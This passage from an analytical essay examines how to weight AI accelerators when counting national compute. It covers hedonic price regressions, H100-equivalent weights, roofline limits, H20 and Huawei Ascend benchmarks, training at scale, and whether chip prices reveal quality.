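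The results also depend on the sample. The 2017 draft covered 2009 to 2015, and its nine-regressor model gave a fall of 14.56% a year. That figure is the average change in log price, equivalent to a 13.6% fall in price. Most of the difference from the final version's 9% comes from the draft's last pair of years, when the model estimates a 26% fall from 93 observations.

### Does a better fit mean a better measure of quality?

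When the Bureau's analysts tested the eight regressors they had added to the speed score, the regressors clearly helped to explain prices in every pair of years. So the single-benchmark regression leaves out features that buyers pay for. But this doesn't show that 9% is the right answer, because the nine regressors overlap. A chip's benchmark scores depend on its clock speed, cores and cache, which are already in the regression.

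Overlapping characteristics produce strange coefficients. In the nine-regressor model for 2012 and 2013, the coefficient on the speed score is −2.43, which taken literally means that a chip 10% faster at single tasks costs 21% less, other things equal. Since the time dummy depends on these coefficients, the model treats rising speed scores as falling quality, which the other terms must offset. Byrne and colleagues had the same problem when they combined SPEC scores with technical characteristics. The SPEC coefficient was positive and significant in slightly less than half of their regressions, and significantly negative in two.

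One of the Bureau's quarterly regressions, for the first half of 2009, explains 98% of the variation in prices with seven characteristics and only 45 observations. Its coefficients imply that raising a chip's base frequency by 10% multiplies its price by about 120, and an equally implausible negative coefficient on turbo frequency cancels most of this effect. Yet the estimated price change, a fall of 3.6%, looks ordinary. Coefficients like these can still predict prices well as long as the chips' characteristics keep moving together, but they don't measure what each characteristic is worth.

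A good fit mostly means that the regression explains price differences between chips on sale at about the same time, but a price index depends on how quality changes from one period to the next. If Intel redesigned its cores to do more work per clock cycle, a regression on clock speed, cores and cache could explain prices almost perfectly and still show no improvement in quality.

The 512 specifications are all the combinations of the nine regressors. Their estimates run from a fall of 45% a year to a rise of about 8%, and the speed score alone gives the steepest fall. In the 2017 draft, four other specifications gave steeper falls than the speed score alone. The average of 14% has no special status, because it would have shifted if the analysts had added another regressor that closely tracked the number of cores. The range among the specifications that explain over 95% of the variation in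 prices is more informative. They all show falls of roughly 8% to 15%, though they agree partly because they share most of their regressors.

Some outside evidence weighs against a fall as steep as 42%. According to Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel were puzzled that the official price index for computers had also fallen slowly, and suspected that it might be wrong too. Sawyer and So cite a trade-press review that put the total performance gain of Intel's chips from 2011 to 2015 at about 25%. Even with an elasticity of 2.6 and no change in list prices, that gives a fall of only about 13% a year.

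The most reasonable reading seems to be that quality-adjusted prices fell by between 10% and 30% a year. The lower end is close to the best-fitting models, and the upper end comes from the benchmark that accounts for multiple cores. With flat spending, the quantity bought would have grown by anywhere from 1.5-fold to 4.2-fold in four years.

### Small samples and prices that never change

The design of Adams and Sawyer's simulations helps explain why the time-dummy index came closest to the target. They drew leaving, entering and continuing chips from three separate distributions based on Intel's data, and kept the price of each continuing chip fixed. A time-dummy regression with extra indicators for entering and leaving chips suits this market better than the plain version, but it requires estimating more coefficients.

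The average size of an index's error depends on its bias, which is how far off it is on average, and on its scatter from one sample to the next:

(typical error)² = bias² + scatter²

Suppose the version with extra indicators correctly measures the price change in the whole simulated market, a fall of 2.1% in late 2017. In samples as small as the real one, the plain index has a bias of about 0.5 percentage points and a scatter of about 1.1, so its typical error is 1.2. The version with the indicators has a bias of only 0.1 points, but its scatter and typical error are both 1.4. The pattern was similar in late 2012, when prices fell about 4% in a quarter. The plain index typically missed by about 1.5 points, and the imputation indexes by about 1.9.

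In the real data for late 2017, the indicators show that the 12 new chips were listed about 27% below the price the regression predicts from their characteristics. This discount barely moves the plain index, which counts each model equally, because the new chips were only 13% of the models on sale. If new chips had made up half of sales, an index weighted by sales would have fallen much further. This supports Byrne and colleagues' concern about giving old list prices too much weight.

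Some economists prefer a two-step method that Erickson and Pakes published in 2011, because it also allows for quality that the data don't record. Rodriguez (2026) writes the steps as follows, in the notation used here:

first step: ln p₁ = Σ b x + u

second step: ln p₂ − ln p₁ = Σ c x + k u + v

The first step regresses the log price in the earlier period on the characteristics x and uses the residual u as a stand-in for unrecorded quality. The second step uses the chips on sale in both periods to estimate how price changes depend on x and u. The analyst then predicts price changes for new and discontinued chips.

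If no continuing chip changes price, the left side of the second step is zero for every chip, so the coefficients c and k are also zero. The method then predicts no price change for any chip, however good the new ones are. Adams and Sawyer left the method out of their simulations for this reason. It works better for goods whose prices fall while they are still being sold. Using retail sales data on products such as headphones and memory cards, Ehrlich and colleagues found that it adjusted prices for quality more than the time-dummy method did.

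### H100e as a one-characteristic hedonic function

The H100e formula can be written as a hedonic function with peak 8-bit speed s as its only characteristic:

quality weight = (s ÷ 1,979)^b, with b = 1

The elasticity of one is an assumption, so the next table shows how other values would change the results for the fleet of 230,000 chips described earlier. The value of 0.7 is close to the one in the invented example of chip prices, and 1.6 and 2.6 are typical of the Intel regressions. AI chips may have quite different elasticities.

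| Elasticity b | Weight of one H20 | Weight of one B200 | B200s' share of the fleet's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 1 (H100e) | 0.15 | 2.5 | 27% |
| 1.6 | 0.05 | 4.3 | 52% |
| 2.6 | 0.007 | 10.8 | 84% |

A higher elasticity favors the country with the faster chips. China's average chip is slower than America's, so an elasticity above one would widen the American lead and an elasticity below one would narrow it.

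H100e resembles the regression on the speed score alone, which gave the steepest fall of the 512 regressions, because both use one number for quality and ignore features that buyers pay for. An H200 counts the same as an H100 in H100e despite the H200's better memory, just as the three Intel chips have almost the same speed score.

H100e differs from the Intel regression in an important way, because nobody fits it to prices. The Intel regression probably went wrong because its speed coefficient absorbed the value of cores and cache. The H100e elasticity is fixed at one, so it can't absorb the value of memory, which gets no weight. The 45% result is therefore not evidence that H100e exaggerates growth. In Li's comparison, the capacity to serve AI agents grew faster than 8-bit computing power, so H100e understated growth for that use.

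There is also a physical argument for an elasticity of one. For work that splits easily, two chips that each perform 1,000 trillion operations per second can replace one chip that performs 2,000 trillion.

Byrne and colleagues' argument for benchmarks still applies to H100e, because peak speed, like clock speed, is a datasheet figure and not a measurement of completed work. Clock speed tracked the performance of Intel's chips for years, until the chips' design changed. Peak speed could also stop tracking performance if chipmakers add arithmetic units faster than they improve the memory and links that supply those units with data.

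## How well does peak speed predict what a chip delivers?

For years, chipmakers have added arithmetic units faster than they have improved memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while their memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, speed grows elevenfold in five years and bandwidth less than threefold.

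Peak speed predicts a chip's output well only when arithmetic is the bottleneck. In published tests with many users, it has usually predicted a chip's performance relative to an H100 to within about a factor of two. With a single user, the prediction can be off by more than a factor of ten.

### The roofline model

A chip can't work faster than its arithmetic units allow, or faster than its memory can supply them with data. Engineers express this as the roofline model, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use to compare AI chips:

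operations per second ≤ the lower of P and B × I

- P is the chip's peak speed.
- B is its memory bandwidth, in bytes per second.
- I is the arithmetic intensity of the job, the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory.

On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit slopes upward and then goes flat at P. The corner is at I = P ÷ B, the critical intensity, which is about 590 operations per byte for the H100. Memory bandwidth limits jobs below that figure, and arithmetic speed limits jobs above it.

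Text generation, which engineers call decode, has a very low intensity. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, the chip performs two operations for each one-byte parameter it reads, so the intensity is 2. The limit is therefore

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

which is where the earlier figure of 48 tokens a second on an H100 comes from. If the chip serves N users together, each byte it reads helps to produce N tokens, and the intensity rises to 2N. An H100 needs about 295 users to reach its arithmetic limit.

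Prompt processing, or prefill, is different because the chip has all of the user's text from the start and can run every token through each parameter it reads. A 2,000-token prompt could have an intensity of up to 4,000, and the limit becomes

tokens per second = peak speed ÷ operations per token

or about 14,000 on an H100. Real intensities are lower because the chip also has to read and write intermediate results. *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024) calculates 1,024 for one typical layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is still well above the critical value. For Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that decode needs about 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

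Arithmetic speed also limits training if the chips can exchange data quickly enough, because each pass covers thousands of tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token instead of two, because the chip must also calculate how to adjust the parameter. At its 8-bit peak, an H100 could train this model on at most about 4,700 tokens a second.

The next table gives each chip's weight under both limits. The B200 and 910C bandwidths come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), and the figures for Huawei's new 950 chips come from Epoch AI and a reference page, *Ascend 910*.

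| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | Critical intensity | Weight by speed | Weight by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 74 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 590 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 410 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 5,000 | 8.0 | 625 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,520 | 3.2 | 475 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
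| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 1,030 | 1.6 | 650 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 1,030 | 4.0 | 260 | 0.52 | 1.2 |

The two weights are close for most of these chips but differ widely for the H20 and the 950DT. Huawei builds the 950PR and 950DT around the same processor, so an H100e total counts them as equal, although the 950DT can generate text up to 2.5 times as fast.

### The H20 against the H100

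An H20 is worth 0.15 of an H100 when arithmetic is the limit and 1.2 when bandwidth is. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, so the choice between these weights, which differ eightfold, greatly affects its national total. The table shows how the H20's value for generating text with the same 70-billion-parameter model depends on the number of users.

| Users served at once | H100 (tokens per second, at most) | H20 (tokens per second, at most) | H20 relative to H100 |
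|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 | 1.2 |
| 37 | 1,770 | 2,110 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 6,130 | 2,110 | 0.34 |
| 300 or more | 14,100 | 2,110 | 0.15 |

With 37 users, the H20's arithmetic units are fully busy, and more users add nothing. The H100 keeps gaining until it has about 300.

These figures leave out the record that the chip keeps of each user's conversation and rereads for every token. Patel and Singh estimate that for Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, the record reaches 1.3 gigabytes after 4,000 tokens. Even with unlimited users, the chip would perform about 108 operations per byte. That is above the H20's critical intensity but far below the H100's, so an H20 would always do at least about 0.8 of an H100's work. Patel and Singh argue that this part of text generation, called decode, stays bandwidth-bound however many users there are. *SPAD* (2025), a study of specialized chips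 for prefill and decode, finds instead that decode shifts toward the arithmetic limit when the chip serves many users. Both can be right, because the size of the record varies between models. DeepSeek's recent models compress it about tenfold, which raises the intensity to roughly 1,100, enough for the H100 to reach its arithmetic limit.

Two tests allow a rough comparison on real hardware. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (May 2025) reported results for DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2025), by a team that serves models for the Chinese company Ant Group, reported results for the closely related DeepSeek-R1 on H20s. Both tests used prompts of about 4,000 tokens and the open-source serving program SGLang.

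| Tokens per second per chip | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 6,290 | 2,060 | 0.33 |
| Writing text | 2,170 | 710 | 0.33 |

For prompts, the H20 did more than twice as well as its peak speed implies, processing 7.0 tokens for every trillion operations per second of peak speed, against 3.2 for the H100. One likely reason is that the H100 test spread the model over 32 chips in four machines, while the H20 test kept it inside one machine, where the links are faster. For writing, the ratio of 0.33 almost matches the table's 0.34 for 128 users, the number per chip in the H100 test. That is partly luck, since DeepSeek's models are built differently from the 70-billion-parameter example. The true ratio may also be lower, because the H20 team had four more months of software improvements and the H100 test only simulated one of the speedups that the H20 test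 used.

Zhang and colleagues also show that what limits the H20's output depends on how many users it serves. They used speculative decoding, which predicts several tokens ahead and checks them all in one pass, to make use of idle arithmetic units. With one user per chip, predicting more tokens ahead raised output by 21%. With 32 users, it lowered output by 18% because no arithmetic units were idle.

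The H20 does best with a single user. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens a second on one machine with a 141-gigabyte version of the H20. Others had reported 383.7 for the B300, a recent Nvidia chip. That makes the B300 only 1.4 times as fast, though its peak 16-bit speed is about 17 times the H20's. The H20 team had tuned its software for this case, which may inflate the result a little.

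The speed that users expect affects what other chips deliver too. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 2,965 tokens a second for an H200 with no minimum speed per user, but 982, about a third as many, when each user must get 50 tokens a second.

If the work divides easily, using more chips can make up for each chip being slower. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, matching an H100's 16-bit speed takes 2.6 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which together cost about $42,000 and draw about 1,050 watts, 50% more than the H100's 700. Their cost is slightly less than the H100's launch price of $44,000 but 30% to 70% more than the $25,000 to $32,000 that large buyers paid in 2024.

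### Memory capacity and links between chips

An H100 has room for the 70-gigabyte model and about seven 4,000-token conversations, and a 96-gigabyte H20 has room for about 20. Each chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full memory once, so the H20 can write at most about 830 tokens a second and the H100 about 300. If each chip works alone, one H20 is worth 2.8 H100s, which is more than either weight in the table.

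Connecting chips removes most of that advantage. DeepSeek's models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides most of the parameters into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The LMSYS team spread the experts across 72 H100s, so each chip held a small part of the model and had memory left for about four times as many users. Output per machine was 5.2 times what the team got when every pair of machines held its own copy of the model.

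The drawback is that tokens must travel between chips at every layer. When Zhang and colleagues spread the experts over 32 H20s instead of 16, output per chip with 32 users fell from 675 to 585 tokens a second. The share of traffic that stayed on the fast links inside each machine fell from about half to about a quarter.

Nvidia's H800 has the same arithmetic speed and memory as the H100, but its links to other chips run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a Huawei study, cites DeepSeek measurements in which an H800 read 7,839 prompt tokens a second and wrote 2,325, slightly more than the H100s in the LMSYS test. DeepSeek seems to have made up for the slower links with engineering rather than extra chips. Its software splits each group of users in two, so that the chips compute for one half while the other half's data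 is in transit.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 chips with fast links among all of them. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) found that each chip processed prompts 3.8 times as fast as an H100 and generated text 4.8 times as fast. Part of the gain came from 4-bit arithmetic, and with only 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic the ratios were about 2.7 for prompts and 3.3 for text. The prompt ratio is close to the chip's H100e weight of 2.5, but the text ratio is well above both that weight and the bandwidth weight of 2.4, probably because of the rack's links and larger memory. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tested a newer DeepSeek model and found results up to five times better from the rack than from B200s in groups of eight, although an H100e total treats the two kinds of chip as equal.

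Huawei's competing system, the CloudMatrix 384, joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Huawei says bandwidth between machines is less than 3% below bandwidth inside them. The table compares the system with 72 of Nvidia's B200-class chips.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | 72-chip Nvidia rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (H100e) | 296 | 180 | 1.6 |
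| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Power (kilowatts) | about 550 | about 156 | 3.5 |

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 42 CloudMatrix systems use about 23 megawatts. The figure for Nvidia assumes that each chip in the rack needs 2.17 kilowatts, including data center overhead, which is what Shan and colleagues give for a B200. Huawei's system therefore has more memory than Nvidia's and uses roughly the same power per gigabyte, but it uses about twice as much power per unit of peak speed.

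### Software

Software can change a chip's output more than a new hardware generation does. DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026, and Shan and colleagues tested it repeatedly on several chips. On release day, AMD's MI355X gave each user only one or two tokens a second, slower than most people read. Within 26 days its throughput had risen more than a hundredfold, mainly because AMD's engineers replaced generic code with routines written for the chip. Nvidia's B200 worked well from the start, but its throughput per megawatt still rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second in six weeks. A quality weight based on release-day tests would have been far too low for the AMD chip a month later.

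Huawei's chips have also improved, but they take more work to use. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu 2026) describes running two versions of a DeepSeek model on 16 Ascend 910 chips at a Chinese university. Getting them to work took twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's version of the serving program. Yu had to turn off several speed features to get correct results, and a separate program checked every 30 seconds whether the service had crashed. Total throughput peaked at about four simultaneous request streams and then fell. Yu ran no comparison on Nvidia chips and warns that the measurements are not a controlled benchmark, so they can't be used to set a weight. They suggest that an organization without help from Huawei's engineers gets much less from the chip than Huawei's own tests indicate.

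If poor software halves a chip's output, the owner can make up the loss with more hardware, but this takes twice as many chips and twice as much electricity. Hiring engineers to improve the software is usually cheaper, though it takes time.

### Tests of Huawei's chips

The most detailed published test of the Ascend 910C is Huawei's own. Huawei ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 chips of a CloudMatrix 384, using 96 to read prompts and 160 to write text, with software it tuned with the Chinese company SiliconFlow. Each prompt-reading chip processed 5,655 tokens a second and each writing chip produced 1,943, about 90% of the H100's results in the LMSYS test. When Huawei cut the time allowed per output token from 50 milliseconds to 15, output per writing chip fell to 538 tokens a second.

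Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* reports a less favorable result from DeepSeek's researchers. Much of the difference may come from the baseline, since Huawei compared its tuned software with open-source software on the H100. The same 910C figures are 72% of DeepSeek's own H800 measurements for processing prompts and 84% for generating text. The 910C's H100e weight of 0.77 is in the middle of all these results, so it seems about right for running models.

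Tests also overstate what a chip does in daily service. DeepSeek's live service processed 4,026 prompt tokens a second per H800, about half what DeepSeek measured in tests. That gap is larger than the gap between the 910C and the H100 in any of these comparisons.

The 910C has no circuits for FP8, so Huawei ran the model in INT8. On 14 of 16 benchmarks, the converted model scored within one percentage point of DeepSeek's official service, which supports giving the chip full credit for running models. A developer who wants to train in FP8, as DeepSeek does, would have to train in a 16-bit format on the 910C, where the chip is worth only about 0.38 of an H100.

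Evidence on the newer Ascend 950 is thinner. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax gets 1,589 tokens a second per chip, level with rival models on Nvidia's GB300. But MiniMax compared different models, and a model that needs fewer operations per token runs faster on any chip. Cunningham calculates that the GB300 produces about three times the 950DT's output when both run the same models. The two results are too far apart to average, and Cunningham's calculations at least hold the model constant.

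Other Chinese claims have the same weakness. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that Iluvatar CoreX's chip beat the H200 on selected measures in benchmarks the company ran itself. Outside testing has only begun. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, measured the 950PR's arithmetic and memory speed, which tests parts of the roofline but not a complete model. In June, Shan and colleagues promised to run the same benchmark on Huawei's chips, the H200 and the B200. No independent comparison seems to be available yet, so any measured weight for the 950 series depends on figures from its makers or customers.

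### Training on thousands of chips

Peak speed gives only a lower limit on how long a training run takes. In 2026 the Chinese company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates the work from the roughly 48 billion parameters that the model uses for each token and its 35 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

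At the 910B's peak 16-bit speed, 50,000 chips would finish Meituan's run in about six days. Cunningham assumes they reach only 30% of that speed, the figure Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 of its chips. He also assumes failures, restarts and communication delays take up 25% to 60% of the time. His central estimate is about 33 days, more than five times as long as at peak speed. Meituan has not published the actual duration, and nobody outside the company has verified the run.

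Training also widens the gap between chips. Cunningham estimates that training a larger model would take 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's 950DTs and about five days on 50,000 GB300s. Peak speed accounts for a factor of about five. The other factor of two comes from his assumptions about how much of each chip's speed and time goes into useful work, which no public test has measured side by side.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a smaller ratio. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, he reportedly equated 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. By peak speed, one B-series chip matches about 3.2 of Huawei's 910C chips or 4.8 of its 950 series, so four to one fits a mixture of the two. Cunningham considers four to one reasonable for running models but too generous to Huawei for training.

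Chinese developers' choices are consistent with this. DeepSeek said it had optimized V4 for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that the company used some in training, but neither established that the main training run used them. Blablová and Rahman note that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek may change course, since DIGITIMES (2026) reports that it plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027.

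Adding chips can't always make up for weaker chips in training, because all the chips in a run have to stay synchronized. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a run on 1,000 chips would have a failure about every two days, and a run on 50,000 about every 53 minutes. Each failure can stop the whole run until engineers replace the chip and restart from the last saved copy. Communication also takes longer as the group grows, so a developer who needs five weak chips for every strong one also needs a better network and better recovery software.

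Blablová and Rahman reported in July 2025 that Huawei's disclosed training runs had used several thousand chips, compared with hundreds of thousands for frontier models. Meituan's 50,000-chip cluster is much larger, but if its chips are 910Bs, it has only the 16-bit speed of about 19,000 H100s. Huawei has announced a system of more than 520,000 of its 950DT chips, or about 265,000 H100e. It is still unknown whether a developer can keep that many chips working on one model.

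## Can chip prices supply the quality weights?

Statistical agencies judge how much better one product is than another by what buyers pay for each. For chips, this would mean taking the quality weights from market prices instead of peak speed. In 2024 an H20 sold for about 43% of the price of an H100, but it counts as 15% of an H100 in H100e. Buyers may have paid extra for the H20's fast memory, which peak speed doesn't measure, or they may have had no better chip to buy. Both explanations seem partly right. Chip price data are too scarce and too distorted to supply the weights alone, but they can help check weights from datasheets and tests.

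### A hedonic regression for accelerators

A time-dummy regression for AI chips, covering two neighboring years, might look like this:

ln p = a + b₁ ln(speed) + b₂ ln(bandwidth) + b₃ ln(memory) + b₄ ln(links) + b₅ ln(power) + d D + e

The five characteristics are the chip's peak 8-bit speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, link speed and maximum power use. A chip's quality weight would be its predicted price divided by the H100's predicted price in the same year. In H100e, b₁ is 1 and the other four coefficients are zero. The sign of b₅ is hard to predict, because buyers dislike paying for electricity but chips that draw more power tend to be better in other ways.

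The equation has seven coefficients to estimate. For 2025, Epoch AI has separate price estimates for only four Nvidia products: the H20, the H100 and H200 together, the GB200, and the GB300 (the last two are the usual rack-mounted forms of the B200 and B300). Adding 2024 brings two more prices, both for chips already included. With six prices and seven unknowns, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. AMD's chips would add a few prices, but the first official regression for desktop processors used 81 and still did not show whether prices had risen or fallen.

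Most of these prices are also estimates. The H20 price comes from press reports of $12,000 to $15,000 a card and from analysts who put 2024 sales at about a million units for over $12 billion. For the H100, Nvidia's chief executive gave totals that work out to $25,000 a chip, while Epoch AI estimates about $30,000 from its revenue model. Epoch AI cannot separate the H100 from the H200. The two chips differ only in memory, so separate prices would show what buyers pay for it.

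Some price estimates contain an assumption about quality. Epoch AI reasons that the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, that memory costs about $15 a gigabyte, and that Nvidia keeps about 75% of the price as gross margin. It therefore estimates that the B300 is about $6,000 more expensive. A regression on such prices would put buyers' valuation of memory at $60 a gigabyte, which is just the assumed cost divided by 0.25.

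No statistical agency appears to publish a hedonic index for AI accelerators. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses its hedonic method for desktop, notebook and server microprocessors, and its description does not mention GPUs. Researchers have come closer by tracking cost against one characteristic at a time. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that, after accounting for new types of chip and cloud computing, the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, chart the cost of leading GPUs per unit of speed and per unit of memory bandwidth.

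The costs of speed and memory bandwidth can fall at very different rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release prices of Nvidia's data center chips doubled about every five years, much more slowly than speed or memory bandwidth. At the rates they measured, a unit of speed gets 29% cheaper each year and a unit of bandwidth only 6% to 7% cheaper. A hedonic index would fall at a rate between these, depending on b₁ and b₂, which nobody can yet estimate reliably.

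### Elasticities implied by pairs of chips

If speed were the only characteristic, two chips would be enough to calculate its elasticity:

b = ln(price ratio) ÷ ln(speed ratio)

Epoch AI's central price estimates for 2024 are $12,200 for the H20 and $28,200 for the H100. The H20 had 0.43 times the H100's price and 0.15 times its speed, so b is the ratio of the natural logs, −0.84 ÷ −1.90, or 0.44. For 2025, Epoch AI puts the H100 at $25,600 and the GB200 between $33,000 and $42,000. At the geometric mean of that range, $37,200, the GB200 cost 1.45 times as much as the H100 for about 2.5 times the speed, so b is 0.41.

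The A100 and H100 don't fit the pattern of the first two results, which seem to support each other. In 2023, the older A100 cost between $10,000 and $15,000, while the H100 cost about $30,700.

| Pair | Price ratio | Speed ratio | Implied elasticity | Range, from the ends of the price estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 to H100, 2024 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.61 |
| GB200 to H100, 2025 | 1.45 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.10 to 0.71 |
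| A100 to H100, 2023 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.51 to 1.09 |

Asking prices for complete servers give another value for the elasticity. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* lists a median price per chip of $68,035 for new eight-chip B300 servers and $40,555 for new eight-chip H100 servers. The ratio of 1.68 implies an elasticity of just under 0.6. But sellers ask from $400,000 to $682,000 for a B300 server, so prices for the same machine vary by about the same ratio as the median prices of the two chip generations.

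Adding memory bandwidth as a second characteristic shows how fragile these numbers are. Two pairs of chips are just enough to solve for two elasticities. The first two rows of the table give 0.44 for speed and −0.03 for bandwidth, as if buyers placed no value on faster memory. Replacing the H20 with the A100, which has a bandwidth of about 2 trillion bytes a second, changes the elasticities to 1.1 for speed and about −0.75 for bandwidth, which would mean that buyers pay less for a chip with faster memory when speed is held constant.

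Still, all the central estimates are below one. Buyers of slow chips paid more per unit of speed, about $82,000 per H100e for the H20 in 2024, compared with $28,000 for the H100. If an H20 counted as 0.43 of an H100, the 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally would equal 645,000 H100e instead of 225,000. If a Blackwell counted as 1.45, the 3 million that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025 would equal about 4.4 million H100e instead of 7.5 million.

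### When prices reveal quality

Suppose a company can buy as many of two chips as it wants at fixed prices, and it buys some of each. The last dollar it spends on each chip must be worth about the same to the company, or it would move money from one to the other. For that buyer, the price ratio is a good quality weight, but the AI chip market rarely meets these conditions.

Because of export controls, mostly different companies bought the H20 and the H100. Chinese firms could not legally buy the H100, and firms elsewhere had little reason to want an H20. The H20's price therefore shows what it was worth to buyers whose alternatives were Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and rented ones. The problem is even clearer with the H800, which Epoch AI gives the same price range as the H100 despite its slower links. A regression that took those prices at face value would assign no value to link speed.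 Some reports put the H800's street price as high as $69,000, which would imply that slower links make a chip more valuable.

Chinese buyers did have some choice between the H20 and Huawei's chips. Blablová and Rahman put the price of an Ascend 910B at about $16,000. That is 1.4 times Epoch AI's 2025 price for the H20, while the 910B's peak speed is 2.3 times the H20's, so the elasticity of price with respect to peak speed is again about 0.4. Buyers who could choose were apparently willing to pay for the H20's faster memory and Nvidia's software. That fits the tests in which the H20 delivered about a third of an H100's output, more than twice its H100e weight. But the export controls that created this market also shelter Huawei from Nvidia's better chips, so the 910B's price may be well above what it could sell for elsewhere.

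Shortages also distort prices. In 2023 Nvidia reportedly could not meet demand for the H100. When a seller rations a scarce chip instead of raising its price, some buyers would pay more than the price, and a price-based weight understates the chip's quality. Newer chips are usually the scarce ones, so shortages push the implied elasticity down. This may explain part of the low figure for the GB200, since few buyers would choose an H100 in 2025 if they could get 2.5 times the speed for 1.45 times the price. Those who bought H100s may have been unable to get a GB200, or may have wanted chips that matched their existing clusters.

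Other chips are never sold on an open market. Epoch AI estimates the price of Google's TPUs from the cost of their components and an estimate of the margin earned by Broadcom, Google's supplier. Suppose two chips do the same work and each costs $6,400 to make, about what Epoch AI estimates for a B200. If one seller keeps 75% of the price and the other 50%, they charge $25,600 and $12,800, and price weights would give the second chip half the weight of the first. A country that relied on chips designed by its own companies would seem to have less compute only because it paid less for them.

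Software also affects chip prices but isn't listed on datasheets. *Terabyte-Scale Analytics in the Blink of an Eye* (2025) compared database queries on machines rented from Microsoft and found that AMD's MI300X performed about as well as Nvidia's H100 but cost about 35% less to rent. The MI300X's peak 8-bit speed is about 1.3 times the H100's, so this pair gives a negative elasticity of price with respect to speed. The discount may reflect how much AI software works only, or best, with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. *Hedonic Price Indexes with Unobserved Product Characteristics, and Application to PC's* (Benkard and Bajari, 2003) addressed the problem of unobserved characteristics for personal computers. The AI chip market has far fewer products, which makes it hard to separate the value of CUDA from the value of a chip being made by Nvidia.

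Research co-written by Gorodnichenko, using thousands of online price quotes, found that the prices of even ordinary processors depend on market conditions, such as the number of sellers, as well as on quality. Estimates that left out those conditions understated the fall in processor prices.

### What a hedonic coefficient measures

The economist Ariel Pakes raised a more general objection in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* (2003). A product's price is the cost of making one more unit plus a markup, and the markup depends on which rival products exist and how much buyers want them. The hedonic function therefore describes how cost and markup together vary with a product's characteristics. Its coefficients mix value to buyers, cost to sellers and competition. They can change when a rival launches a product, and they can be negative even for a feature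 that everyone wants.

The objection is especially strong for AI chips. If Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, three quarters of each price is markup, and a regression on Nvidia's prices mostly estimates how the markup varies across chips. A new AMD chip that competed with the B200 but not with the H20 could lower the B200's price and b₁, even though no Nvidia chip had changed.

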